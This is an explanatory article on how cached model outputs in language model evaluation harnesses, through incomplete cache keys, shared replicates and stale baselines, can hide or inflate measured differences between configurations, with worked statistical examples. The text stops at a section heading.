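# How cached model outputs can distort comparisons in language model evaluations

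## What do evaluation harnesses store, and why?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare different models, or different prompts, sets of tools or programs built around the same model. An *evaluation harness* is the software that sends each question to a model, collects the answer and scores it. Model calls cost money and take time, so many harnesses can save answers and reuse them later, which is called caching. But caching distorts a comparison when a run that needed a fresh answer receives an old one, because two measurements that look independent are then based on the same text.

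### From question to score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source harness developed with Meridian Labs, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the questions and their target answers, a solver answers each question, and a scorer grades the answers. In one tutorial example, the question is how to store passwords securely in an authentication system's database, and the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt.

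The solver first builds the prompt, here by putting an instruction before the question to reply briefly as a computer security expert. The harness then sends the model a request, which consists of the prompt, the model's name and some settings. The model returns a *generation*, which is one output text for one request. Good answers to this question can differ in wording, so the scorer uses a language model to judge whether the generation matches the target. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and after the last question the harness averages the scores into an accuracy. *Entry Points*, the programming guide to lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used open-source harness, describes an evaluation loop with the same order: build the requests, send them, collect the responses, score them, and aggregate.

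Two of the settings in the request, temperature and seed, govern chance. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every token $i$ it could write next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible tokens. If there are only two tokens and one scores a point higher than the other, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. By convention, temperature 0 means always picking the highest-scoring token. At any higher temperature, a random number generator picks the token, and the *sampling seed* is the number that starts the generator.

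### Why evaluators ask more than once

A model picks each token based on the tokens before it, so one different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. A fixed seed would in principle reproduce the same picks, but *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable model reasoning is, points out that commercial services seldom guarantee this. *GardenBench* (2026), a benchmark cheap enough to run every day, cites an experiment by Cui and Alexander in which models given the same prompt ten times produced different outputs across runs, even with the same prompting strategy and temperature.

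The differences can be large enough to affect the score on a whole benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one *configuration* on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require a model to use external tools. A configuration is one complete setup of model, prompts, tools, sampling settings and surrounding program. The mean score was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, so someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either extreme. Some of that spread came from the marking. A language model wrote and applied new marking criteria for each run, so the same task could be marked by different criteria each time.

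Evaluators therefore often request several generations for the same question under the same configuration. Each generation is a *replicate*, and some harnesses, including Inspect, call one full pass over the benchmark an epoch. The number of replicates varies with the size of the benchmark. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in fall 2025 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, ran the 30 questions of the mathematics test AIME25 ten times but ran MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, only once. On a 30-question test, a single changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 8 times on the mathematics set MATH Level 5.

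Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness in generation, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026) separate the two in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each, for 15,840 judged runs in all. On their benchmark, two or three runs were enough to estimate the size of each component, and they regard that estimate, more than a more precise average, as the main reason to repeat runs. Each run must generate a new answer, because copies of one answer don't show how much answers vary.

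Evaluators also have several ways to combine the replicates of a question. Inspect takes the mean by default, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page lists others, including the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the probability that all *k* do. The choice can greatly change the score. In the institute's security tests, described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, models had ten attempts at each task, and the newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once. *GardenBench* cites a result by Mehta in which an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight. If the agent had had the same 60% chance of success on every task and its attempts had been independent, the second score would have been under 2%. The agent must therefore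 have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which a single run could not have revealed.

### A response cache as a lookup table

Replicates multiply the bill. A thousand questions with five replicates each make 5,000 model calls for one configuration, and a comparison needs at least two configurations. A *response cache* cuts the number of calls by saving each generation and returning the saved copy when the same request comes again. The core of it fits in a few lines:

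```
function get_generation(request):
    key = make_key(request)
    if key in cache:
        return cache[key]               # hit: no model call
    generation = call_model(request)    # miss: ask the model
    cache[key] = generation
    return generation
```

The *cache key* is the label under which the cache stores a generation and later looks it up. If a request's key is already in the cache, the request is a *hit*, and the cache returns the stored generation without running the model. Otherwise the request is a *miss*, so the model runs and the cache saves its output.

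Most of the design is in `make_key`, which computes the key for each request. NVIDIA's *Caching*, which documents a component of the company's evaluation software, describes a typical method. The software writes the request out as text with its fields in a fixed order, then runs the text through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a string of 64 characters. That string is the key. The example request contains the question "What is 2+2?", a temperature of 0 and a limit of 512 new tokens. Changing the temperature changes the key, so the cache finds no stored response and the request goes to the model. Two requests with the same content always get the same key. The cache compares only keys, so it treats these requests as one even if the evaluator meant them to be separate.

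### What saved answers are good for

The most obvious reason to store model outputs is that reusing them saves money and time. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, measured the savings on SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming problems. SpecFix asks a model for many candidate programs and tests, then judges how ambiguous a description is by how much the programs disagree. With 20 programs and 10 tests per description, the first run on 100 problems cost $1.10 and took about 1,716 seconds of model time. Running it again from the cache cost nothing. The cache also saved money when the researchers changed the experiment. Doubling the tests to 20 cost $1.36 from scratch but only $0.11 with the first ten already saved. Doubling the programs to 40 cost $1.68 from scratch and $0.84 with the cache. These sums are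 small because the model was cheap and the problems were short, but the same proportional savings would matter a good deal in an evaluation where each attempt runs for hours.

Saved answers also protect a long run against a crash. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* guide explains that Inspect writes finished questions to a log, and a retry runs only those that failed or never finished. If the whole process dies, results that had not yet reached the log stay in a separate buffer on disk for three days. Inspect looks up these results by question and epoch rather than by the content of a request, so they are not strictly a response cache, but a response cache can serve the same purpose. *Response Cache* describes one in lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and other media. Repeating the original command loads the saved responses and calls the model only for new or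 changed requests.

Stored outputs also let an evaluator correct a scorer's mistakes without paying for new answers. If the scorer for the password question accepts "Argon2" but wrongly rejects "bcrypt", the evaluator can fix it and rescore the existing answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* page describes a command that applies a different scorer to an existing log and either keeps the old scores alongside the new ones or replaces them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers scorer crashes in the guide to its Hawk software. If a scorer crashes after an agent has finished its work, the evaluator can repair the scorer and resume without the expense of running the agent again.

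Rescoring also has a scientific use. *Caching System*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's Lighteval harness, recommends using saved predictions to compare different metrics on the same outputs. This ensures that differences between the metrics' results don't come from differences in the model's answers, as they could if the model generated new answers for each metric.

Exact replay helps with debugging and with checking other people's work. A fault that appears only after one particular answer is hard to find if the model never gives that answer again. Dai and colleagues could replay a finished SpecFix run byte for byte, in seconds and without contacting the model's provider. Anyone with a copy of such a cache can exactly repeat the analysis of the stored answers, but the replay doesn't show what the model would write if someone asked it again.

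### Four things called caching

In language model evaluation, "cache" refers to several kinds of storage, only some of which can cause a new run to reuse an old answer.

| What the software stores | What a later run skips | Does an old result come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared prompts | Building the prompts | No, the model still answers |
| Generations | The model call | Yes, the old answer |
| Scores | The scoring, and usually the model call | Yes, the old mark |
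| Intermediate computations for the start of a prompt (prefix cache) | Processing that part of the prompt again | No, the model still answers |

The *CLI Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness lists two caching options with easily confused names, `--cache_requests` and `--use_cache`. Only `--use_cache` saves the model's responses. `--cache_requests` saves prepared prompts, which shortens preparation, but on its own it still leaves every prompt to be sent to the model.

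Evaluation harnesses usually restore stored scores together with the answers they belong to. According to Comet's *Resume an interrupted evaluation*, a guide to its Opik evaluation software, a resumed experiment keeps the outputs and scores of completed runs unchanged and executes only the remaining runs. This is useful after a network failure, but it causes a problem if the evaluator has corrected the scorer in the meantime, because the completed runs would keep scores from the old scorer while the remaining runs would get scores from the new one.

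A *prefix cache* sits on the server that runs the model. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token and reuses them when processing and generating later tokens. OpenAI stores these numbers for prompt beginnings that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, and charges as little as a twentieth of the normal input price for the reused part. The model still processes the new part of the prompt and generates a new response. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a guide from the popular open-source program vLLM, likewise explains that the cache speeds up prompt processing but not answer generation. The model samples tokens at random during generation, so five requests that share a prefix can still produce five different answers, although the stored computations can have small numerical effects.

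A large discount for "cached" tokens on a bill is not evidence that the provider returned an old answer. The caches that can distort a comparison are those that store generations or scores.

### One answer, five times

The simplest example of the failure needs one question and a cache keyed only on the prompt. Dai and colleagues call this design typical and name LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, as an example. Their prompt asks the model to choose a number between 1 and 1000. In their example, three successive calls to the model at temperature 1 return 92, 747 and 131.

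Suppose a harness with the prompt-only cache requests five replicates one after another. The first request is a miss, so the model generates an answer, 92, and the cache stores it under the prompt. The other four requests have the same prompt, so the cache returns 92 each time. Because the harness has received the five answers it requested, it raises no error and scores and averages them as usual.

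If the password question replaced the number, all five scores would be 1 or all five would be 0, depending on the single answer the model gave. The estimated chance of at least one success in five would equal the estimated chance of five successes, so the model would appear perfectly consistent.

Adding the temperature to the key would not help, because all five requests have the same temperature. The key needs a field that differs between them, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* page lists the epoch number as part of Inspect's key. By contrast, lm-evaluation-harness bypasses the cache for requests marked as randomly sampled. A comment in its *LM Base Class* source code explains that the supposedly random generations would otherwise be identical whenever a question is repeated. An *incomplete key* omits a field, such as the replicate number, that is needed to tell apart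 two requests that should not share a generation.

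## Which missing fields let two configurations share the same answers?

An evaluator who compares two configurations needs the cache to store their answers separately. The cache key must therefore change whenever a request changes in a way that could affect the answer. If the evaluator wants several independent answers to one request, the key must also change with each attempt. A key can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

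### Two requirements on a key

Let $r$ stand for a complete request: the exact model version, every message, the available tools, the sampling settings, and anything else that affects the answer. Let $P(y \mid r)$ be the probability that the model returns the answer $y$ to that request, and let $k(r)$ be its key. The requirement about changed requests is then

$$k(r) = k(r') \implies P(y \mid r) = P(y \mid r') \quad \text{for every answer } y.$$

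Two requests may share a key only if each possible answer is as likely for one as for the other. The key must therefore include the *distribution fields*, which are the fields that determine these probabilities. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) describes a system that measures how fast servers run language models, and it states the same rule for stored speed measurements. In that system, any setting that changes a result must change either the file path where the system stores the result or the fingerprint it checks before reusing the result.

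Replicates have the same values in every distribution field, so those fields cannot tell them apart. The cache key also needs *draw fields*, such as the replicate number. When separate runs or configurations should get independent answers, the draw fields must also include an identifier for the run or configuration.

The notes for version 0.6 of lmms-eval describe a cache key that combines a hash of the input, a hash of the generation settings and the code version. Changing the question, the temperature or the code would change the key, but the key has no field for separate draws, so five requests for one question at temperature 0.7 would all share the same key. The speed-measuring system in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* has the same limitation. According to its documentation, a repeated run returns the stored numbers, so each combination of settings has only one independent measurement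 unless the user turns the cache off.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) presents a framework for evaluations with up to millions of examples. Its cache key is a hash of the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum number of tokens. The key omits a replicate number and top-p, a sampling setting that restricts the model to the most probable tokens, so two runs that differ only in top-p would share answers. Mitra built the cache so that evaluators could try new metrics on old answers, and the key is adequate for that. The framework also has modes that always call the model, but an evaluator who leaves the cache in its normal mode and repeats a run at temperature 0.7 to see how much the score varies will see no variation.

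Draw fields also matter within a single run. SpecFix, the tool that Dai and colleagues tested, makes up to three attempts to rewrite a problem description. If a rewrite does not improve the description's score, SpecFix discards it and sends the same prompt again. A prompt-only cache would return the same failed rewrite every time. If each fresh attempt had a 40% chance of success, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time, but three copies of one attempt would succeed only 40% of the time. An evaluator comparing one-attempt and three-attempt versions of SpecFix would then see no difference and might conclude that retrying doesn't help.

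An epoch number in the key would not solve this, because all three attempts happen in the same epoch. It does not separate two runs, either. The key that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents for Inspect contains the model's name and server address, the message history, the epoch number, the generation settings and the tools. Inspect keeps answers for a week by default, so if someone runs the same evaluation with caching twice in that time, epoch 1 of the second run reuses the answers from epoch 1 of the first. This is useful after a crash, but it prevents the runs from showing how much scores vary between them. Two different agent programs can also share a first reply if both begin by sending the model the same messages with the same settings and tools.

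### The replicate number

The clearest documented failure is in the evaluation harness lmms-eval, and its version history, EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases*, records it. Version 0.4.1 introduced a cache so that users could resume an interrupted evaluation, and the notes for version 0.5 presented it as a production-ready way to speed up repeated evaluations and reduce their cost. Version 0.6 added measures of a model's stability, which require several answers to each question at temperature 0.7. In version 0.6.1 the developers reported that the old cache looked up answers by document ID alone, without checking whether the request involved random sampling. When a user asked for several answers at a temperature above 0, every repeat silently returned the same cached response. The developers called this a data corruption bug and deleted the cache.

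With the password question from the earlier example as document 17, the failure looks like this:

```
key = task name + document ID

Run 1, repeat 1   security/17   miss   writes "Use Argon2 with a salt."
Run 2, repeat 1   security/17   hit    reads  "Use Argon2 with a salt."
Run 2, repeat 2   security/17   hit    reads  "Use Argon2 with a salt."
Run 2, repeat 3   security/17   hit    reads  "Use Argon2 with a salt."
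```

Two of the new stability measures were the variance and agreement rate of a model's answers to one question. Run 2 would show zero variance and perfect agreement for any model.

The fault could be easy to miss on a first run. In the sample code in lmms-eval's *Caching and reloading responses*, the guide to the old cache, the program looks up a whole batch of requests before it calls the model. If the cache was empty and all the repeats of a question were in one batch, the program would find none of them in the cache, and the model would answer each one separately. Duplicate answers would appear only when a later or resumed run loaded the saved file.

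The bug affected only users who had turned on the cache and whose model interface used it. The developers removed the cache calls from four interfaces, including the ones for vLLM and for services compatible with OpenAI's. The version history does not include the number of evaluations affected.

Besides the replicate number, the key documented in lmms-eval's guide left out the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the task settings and the question text. It covered only the model, the tasks and the document ID. According to the guide, the harness kept answers in a directory whose name came from a "best-effort" description of the model, such as its version, and from the set of tasks in the run. Each task had its own file in that directory, and each record contained only a document ID and an answer.

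The key was also too specific in one respect. The directory's name depended on the full set of tasks, so running one task alone and then running it with another would use two directories, and the user would pay for the same answers twice. A missing field is a worse mistake, because the cache returns the wrong answer and the harness continues without raising an error.

### The model behind the name

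If the key omits the model, a comparison between two models can end up testing only one of them. In this trace the smaller model runs first and recommends MD5, an old hash function that is unsafe for storing passwords:

```
key = prompt

Run 1   small model   miss   writes "Use MD5."
Run 2   large model   hit    reads  "Use MD5."
```

The harness never calls the large model, and both models score 0 on the question. If the large model had run first and answered correctly, both would have scored 1. The model that runs second is always scored on the first model's cached answer, so which result is wrong depends on the order of the runs.

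llm_batch_helper, a small library for sending many prompts to a model, leaves this risk to its users. Its cache names the file for each answer after a prompt ID, and the function that looks up an answer takes nothing but that ID. Someone who uses the same IDs for two models has to give each model its own folder, or include the model's name in the ID.

The model's name may not be specific enough, because several companies can host the same openly published model. Some hosts store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change its answers. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of tools that try to detect machine-written Russian text, Kirichenko (2026) points out that the publication of a model's weights does not prove which version or precision a hosting service is running. If an evaluator wants to test whether lower precision hurts accuracy, the first run might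 send the questions to a full-precision host and save the answers under the model's name and the prompt. The second run is meant for a low-precision host, but it has the same model name and prompts, so it reads the saved full-precision answers. The evaluator then sees no loss of accuracy, although the low-precision host never received the questions. Including the server's address in the key, as Inspect does, would prevent the second run from reusing the first run's answers.

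A model's name can also stay the same while the model changes. Many providers offer an *alias*, a name such as "assistant-latest" that always refers to the newest version:

```
key = model name + prompt

March   assistant-latest (version 1)   miss   writes version 1's answer
June    assistant-latest (version 2)   hit    reads  version 1's answer
```

An evaluator checking whether the June update had improved the model would find no change. An example command in lmms-eval's old guide used such an alias, `grok-2-latest`. The guide mentioned no expiry date for saved answers, and users had to delete the files themselves to get new ones.

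The harness can't easily fix this by adding the real version to the key, because it has to compute the key before it sends the request, and the provider chooses the version only after the request arrives. The evaluator can instead request a dated version, such as the `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` used in an example in the lmms-eval 0.5 notes. The evaluator can also let saved answers expire, using Inspect's default limit of one week or the optional lifetime in Mitra's cache. Both limits shorten the time during which an old version's answers can be mistaken for a new one's, but a provider can still move an alias within that time.

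### Prompts, tools and limits

Evaluators often run a benchmark twice to compare two system prompts, the general instructions that come before the user's question. If the key contains only the task and the document ID, the second prompt has no effect:

```
key = task name + document ID

Run 1   system prompt "Reply briefly."            miss   writes "bcrypt"
Run 2   system prompt "Reason before answering."  hit    reads  "bcrypt"
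```

The two prompts get the same score on every question that the first run completed. The old lmms-eval key, as documented, would have allowed this because no part of it depended on the prompt. A key that contained the user's question but not the earlier messages would have the same problem. In longer conversations, any two requests that ended with the same message, such as "Please continue," would share a cached answer.

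Sometimes the harness does not have access to the whole prompt. Kirichenko generated texts through four services, two of which used command-line programs that added their own system prompts. Those prompts could not be reconstructed afterward. One program's version changed during text collection, and Kirichenko had no record of the other's version. A harness that used such a program could include its version number in the key, which would at least separate answers from different versions.

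Tools belong in the cache key because they change what a model can do. Suppose the first run has no tools, and the model answers a question about recent news incorrectly from memory. The second run gives the model a search tool. If the key omits tools, the second run gets the first run's wrong answer from the cache and never searches, so the tool appears useless. If the run with the tool goes first, the cache may instead store a request to search. The run without tools would then receive a request that its harness cannot carry out.

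Another easily overlooked field is the limit on the answer's length. Suppose a model with a limit of 256 tokens uses them all on reasoning and never reaches its recommendation. The evaluator notices that the answers are incomplete, raises the limit to 2,048 and runs the benchmark again. If the cache key does not include the limit, the second run reads the same incomplete answers. The score does not change, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that 256 tokens were enough.

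A program can also use information that never appears in the prompt. *promptfoo* is an open-source tool for testing prompts, in which users write templates and fill in variables for each test. Users can also write a Python script, called a provider, that receives the finished prompt and returns an answer. In August 2024, the developer typpo (2024), in *fix: include vars in python provider cache key*, added the variables to the key for these scripts. The change matters when a script uses a variable directly. For example, two tests might both ask "What is the refund policy?" while a variable directs the script to one shop's documents in the first test and another shop's in the second:

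```
key = prompt

Test 1   shop = A   miss   writes "30 days"
Test 2   shop = B   hit    reads  "30 days"
```

When the key includes the variables, the second test misses the cache, so the script searches shop B's documents. The change by typpo links to a related issue but gives no other description, so it does not show whether the old key had distorted anyone's results.

Gaps like these can reappear as software develops. Developers can build a key from an *allow-list*, a list of the settings it should include. When a provider introduces a new setting, the key omits it until a developer adds it to the list. LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call many providers' models, appears to have had this problem. CodSpeed, a service that tracks software performance, lists a proposed LiteLLM fix whose title describes adding parameters from the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface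 for calling models, to the cache key's allow-list. Building the key from the whole request avoids this problem but causes unnecessary misses when a request contains something irrelevant, such as a timestamp.

### Changes to the task and its documents

A benchmark can also change while its name stays the same. A developer might fix a confusing instruction, change the required answer format, or correct a typo in a question. If the cache key uses only names and ID numbers, it will stay the same after such a change.

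A cache key can account for changes to the model but miss changes to the task, as Hugging Face's documentation for Lighteval shows. Lighteval stores predictions by model name, a hash of the model's configuration, and task name. The documentation says that a new cache begins when the model's configuration, weights or generation settings change, but it does not list changes to the task itself.

Lighteval's developers closed this gap in change number 883. The description in lighteval's *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching* explains that they added a hash of the task's configuration to make sure that they were comparing generations from the same version of a task. Suppose that the old version of a task asks for a single letter and the new version asks for an explanation followed by a letter:

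```
key = model + task name + question

Run 1   old task: "Answer with one letter."         miss   writes "B"
Run 2   new task: "Explain, then give one letter."  hit    reads  "B"
```

With the hash, the model answers the questions again whenever the task's settings change. Without it, the second run would score cached answers to the old instruction, so asking for an explanation would appear to make no difference.

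The same change keeps lighteval from mixing up two kinds of results, which it now stores separately. In some benchmarks the model writes an answer. In others, which use *log-likelihood* scoring, the harness measures the probability the model assigns to each of several given answers and picks the most probable. Both kinds of results can come from the same model and question, but one is text and the other is a set of probabilities, so the key needs to include the type of request.

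A hash of the task's settings may still not cover the questions themselves, which usually sit in a separate dataset. Kirichenko discovered this problem in a cache that stored analyses of documents instead of answers from a model. The study's software analyzed the grammar of each text, identified the names in it and converted it into numerical representations of its meaning. It saved all of these results under the document's ID alone. Kirichenko then found that a fault in the collection of the texts had duplicated some sentences, and corrected it. The correction changed 68 of the documents that stayed in the study, but their IDs remained the same:

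```
key = document ID

Before correction   text with duplicated sentences   miss   writes analysis of faulty text
After correction    corrected text                   hit    reads  analysis of faulty text
```

Kirichenko noticed that the cache would have returned outdated analyses for these 68 documents and changed the key before computing the new results. The study compared human-written and machine-written texts, and the duplicated sentences occurred only in the human-written ones, so outdated analyses would have affected only one side of the comparison. They would also have partly undone the correction, because the software would have kept measuring sentences that had been removed.

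The corrected key combines the document's ID with a hash of its text, the version of the cache and the version of the model that performed the analysis. Kirichenko left out the version of the software that cleaned the texts because the hash already detects any change that matters. Including it would have required reanalyzing the other 1,814 documents, which the cleaning had not changed, and would have produced the same results. As a check, Kirichenko analyzed six of the unchanged documents from scratch. The grammar and name results matched the saved ones exactly, and the numerical representations differed only by tiny rounding errors.

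Response caches can have the same weakness. The newer key in lmms-eval includes the document's ID and a hash of the task's settings, but the documented fields for generated answers don't include a hash of the question's text. If someone corrected a question in the dataset without changing its ID or the task's settings, the key would stay the same. *diskcache for caching* (f14-bertolotti, 2025), a proposal for Lighteval, instead computes the key from the document itself, the model's configuration and the type of request.

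The risk is greater if a document's ID is its position in the dataset. If a developer deletes question 5 from a set of 100, each later question moves up one position. A cache that uses the position as the ID would then return the answer to a different question for every item from number 5 on. Most of those answers would be wrong for their new questions, so the score would fall sharply, which is easier to notice than a false tie. The old lmms-eval guide told users to keep document IDs stable between runs, but the cache could not check whether they had.

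### Options for resuming a run

Many harnesses can resume an interrupted run by looking up the questions they have already finished. If the lookup uses only the model name and question number, and the user changes another setting before restarting, the final score can combine answers from two configurations.

Suppose a run of 1,000 questions stops after 600. The evaluator sees that the model is running out of tokens, raises the token limit and resumes. If the saved answers don't record the limit, the harness keeps the first 600 and generates only the last 400 under the new setting, so the final score describes neither configuration. If accuracy was 50% under the old limit and would be 70% under the new one, the combined score would be about 58%, and the harness would report it as the result of the new setting.

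The old lmms-eval cache, which EvolvingLMMs-Lab introduced specifically for resuming, is the only such option with a confirmed fault of this kind. The developers confirmed that it collapsed repeated answers. The documented key implies that it would also mix answers generated under two token limits, but the version history contains no report of this.

The evidence for lm-evaluation-harness is less complete. In *Inquiry about the feature to continue evaluation after abnormal termination*, a discussion opened by minimi-kei (2024), a maintainer explained that when a user repeats a command with `--use_cache`, the harness skips the samples it has already finished. The user must also restart with the same number of GPUs, because each process has its own cache. The maintainer did not say which fields identify a finished sample, so it is unclear from the discussion whether the harness could reuse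 old answers after a setting changes.

The names of fields and functions don't show whether two configurations can share answers, either. flagevalmm's *Models Module* documents the cache in FlagEvalMM, a harness for models that handle images as well as text. The cache's lookup function takes a single piece of text called `question`. The module also includes a function that can hash any data, so a program could pass a hash of the complete request, including the model and its settings, as the `question`. Whether the cache can confuse two configurations therefore depends on what the calling code passes as `question`.

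## What does sharing answers do to the measured difference?

Comparing two configurations gives a difference between their scores, usually with an estimate of how much of it could be due to chance. Shared answers can distort both numbers. They can hide a real gain or show one that doesn't exist. They can also leave the difference right on average but make it look much more precise than it is.

### How chance enters a score

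A benchmark score depends on chance in two ways, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them with a simple model. Suppose the questions are a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score on question $i$ is then

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the average score the configuration would get if it answered question $i$ over and over, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular answer. If the scorer marks answers only right or wrong, $x_i$ is the probability of a right answer. The variance of a score splits into two parts in the same way:

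$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = \operatorname{Var}(x), \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)].$$

The between-question variance $\sigma_b^2$ comes from some questions being harder than others, so a different sample of questions would give a different score. The within-question variance $\sigma_w^2$ comes from the model answering the same question differently each time.

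The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured average and the average over all possible questions and answers. With one answer to each of $n$ questions, it is $\sqrt{(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

Miller works through a case where each question's chance of a right answer is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Then $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$. These sum to 0.25, so the standard error on a hypothetical benchmark of 200 such questions is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on such standard errors are unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, so figures for 200 questions are approximate.

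### When the two configurations share every answer

Let $A$ and $B$ stand for the two configurations' scores on the same question. The variance of the difference between them is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B).$$

The covariance is normally positive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* analysis, which uses the difference on each question to cancel much of the variation in difficulty. The random variation in the answers doesn't cancel, because each configuration generates its own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) relies on the same condition. For a given question, the two models' answers are independent, so the covariance between their scores is zero.

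A shared cache breaks that condition. If configuration $B$ reads all of its answers from $A$'s run, and the same scorer marks them, then $B = A$ on every question. The covariance equals the variance of $A$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = 2\operatorname{Var}(A) - 2\operatorname{Var}(A) = 0.$$

The average difference is also exactly zero, whether $B$ is no better than $A$ or 20 points better.

Two runs with fresh answers rarely agree this closely, even when they use the same configuration. The difference on each question then has a variance of $2\sigma_w^2$. On the constructed 200-question benchmark, this gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and the two totals would match exactly only about one time in twenty.

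Whether the evaluator notices the sharing may depend on how they calculate the interval. A paired analysis of fully shared answers gives a difference of 0 with a zero-width interval, which looks odd. An unpaired analysis combines the two scores' standard errors as if the runs were independent, and gives 0 plus or minus 9.8 points. That looks like an ordinary inconclusive result, so the evaluator may collect more questions, which would also tie if the cache supplied their answers.

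*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proves that evaluations can reach the same conclusions with fewer samples when models share a source of randomness, but each model in that method still generates its own answers.

### When they share only some answers

Partial sharing is harder to spot because the scores still differ. It can happen when the first configuration's run is interrupted, leaving answers to only some of the questions in the cache.

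Let $\Delta_i$ be the true difference between the configurations on question $i$, and let $S$ be the set of questions with shared answers. Each shared question contributes zero, so the expected measured difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured difference}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta_i.$$

If a fraction $h$ of the questions is shared, and the shared questions are no more or less likely than others to show a difference, the measured difference becomes $(1-h)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true average difference. With $h = 0.75$, a real gain of 6 points appears as a gain of 1.5 points. A real loss shrinks in the same way, so a seriously harmful change can look minor.

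The confidence interval doesn't warn the evaluator about this. In a constructed benchmark of 1,000 questions, suppose the new configuration is right and the old one wrong on 160 questions, while the reverse is true on 100. The gain is 6 points. If $q_+$ is the proportion of questions the new configuration wins and $q_-$ the proportion it loses, Wang's formula for the variance of the difference is $q_+ + q_- - (q_+ - q_-)^2$. Now let 750 of the questions share answers, chosen without regard to the outcome:

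| | New wins | Old wins | Measured gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers fresh | 160 | 100 | 6.0 points | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| 750 questions shared | 40 | 25 | 1.5 points | −0.1 to 3.1 |

Sharing cuts the measured gain to a quarter but the standard error only to about half, so a clear result becomes inconclusive. The interval also narrows, and the true gain of 6 points lies far outside it. The evaluator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the new configuration is at most about 3 points better.

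The simple factor $(1-h)$ is inaccurate when the shared questions are unrepresentative. If a harness sends many requests at once and then crashes, the cache is likely to hold mostly short answers, which may belong to easier questions. The baseline already gets most of those right, so sharing them removes little of the new configuration's measured gain. But if the first 750 questions are mathematics problems, the rest are history questions, and the new prompt helps only with mathematics, an interrupted run that finished the mathematics reduces the measured gain to zero, because both configurations share all of those answers.

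### When only the baseline is old

Sharing can also exaggerate a difference. This happens when one configuration reads flawed old answers while the other gets fresh ones.

Take a constructed benchmark of 200 questions and a cache key that omits the token limit. Some time ago the evaluator ran the baseline prompt with a limit of 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, the model would solve 140 questions, but the shorter limit cut off 30 of those answers before the model had finished, so the old run scored only 110. The evaluator now raises the limit to 4,096 and tests a new prompt that in fact makes no difference:

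```
key = model + prompt

Old run   baseline prompt, limit 1,024   miss   writes answers, 110 correct
New run   baseline prompt, limit 4,096   hit    reads  same answers, 110 correct
New run   new prompt, limit 4,096        miss   writes answers, 140 correct
```

The baseline scores 55% and the new prompt 70%. The measured 15-point gain comes entirely from the longer limit.

A significance test would strongly support the false gain. If the two sets of answers otherwise agree, they differ on 30 questions, and the new prompt does better on all of them. Wang describes the *sign test*, which calculates the probability of a result this lopsided if each differing question were equally likely to favor either side. Here that probability is about two in a billion. The test is right that the two sets of answers differ in quality, but it doesn't show whether the prompt or the token limit caused the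 difference. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the false gain would still be 15 points, and its 95% interval would shrink from about 10–20 points to about 13–17.

Other prompts would also look better than they are when compared with the same old baseline. If the evaluator tried five new prompts that made no difference, all five would appear to gain about 15 points. A prompt that lowered performance and solved only 125 questions would appear to gain 7.5 points, although the baseline would solve 15 more questions than that at the new limit.

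Evaluators can easily create this pattern because they usually change the new configuration and leave the baseline alone, so only the baseline's requests still match old answers in the cache. If the provider has since improved the model behind an alias, the update makes the new prompt look better than it is. If the provider has made the model worse, a useful prompt can look harmful.

### When the replicates are copies

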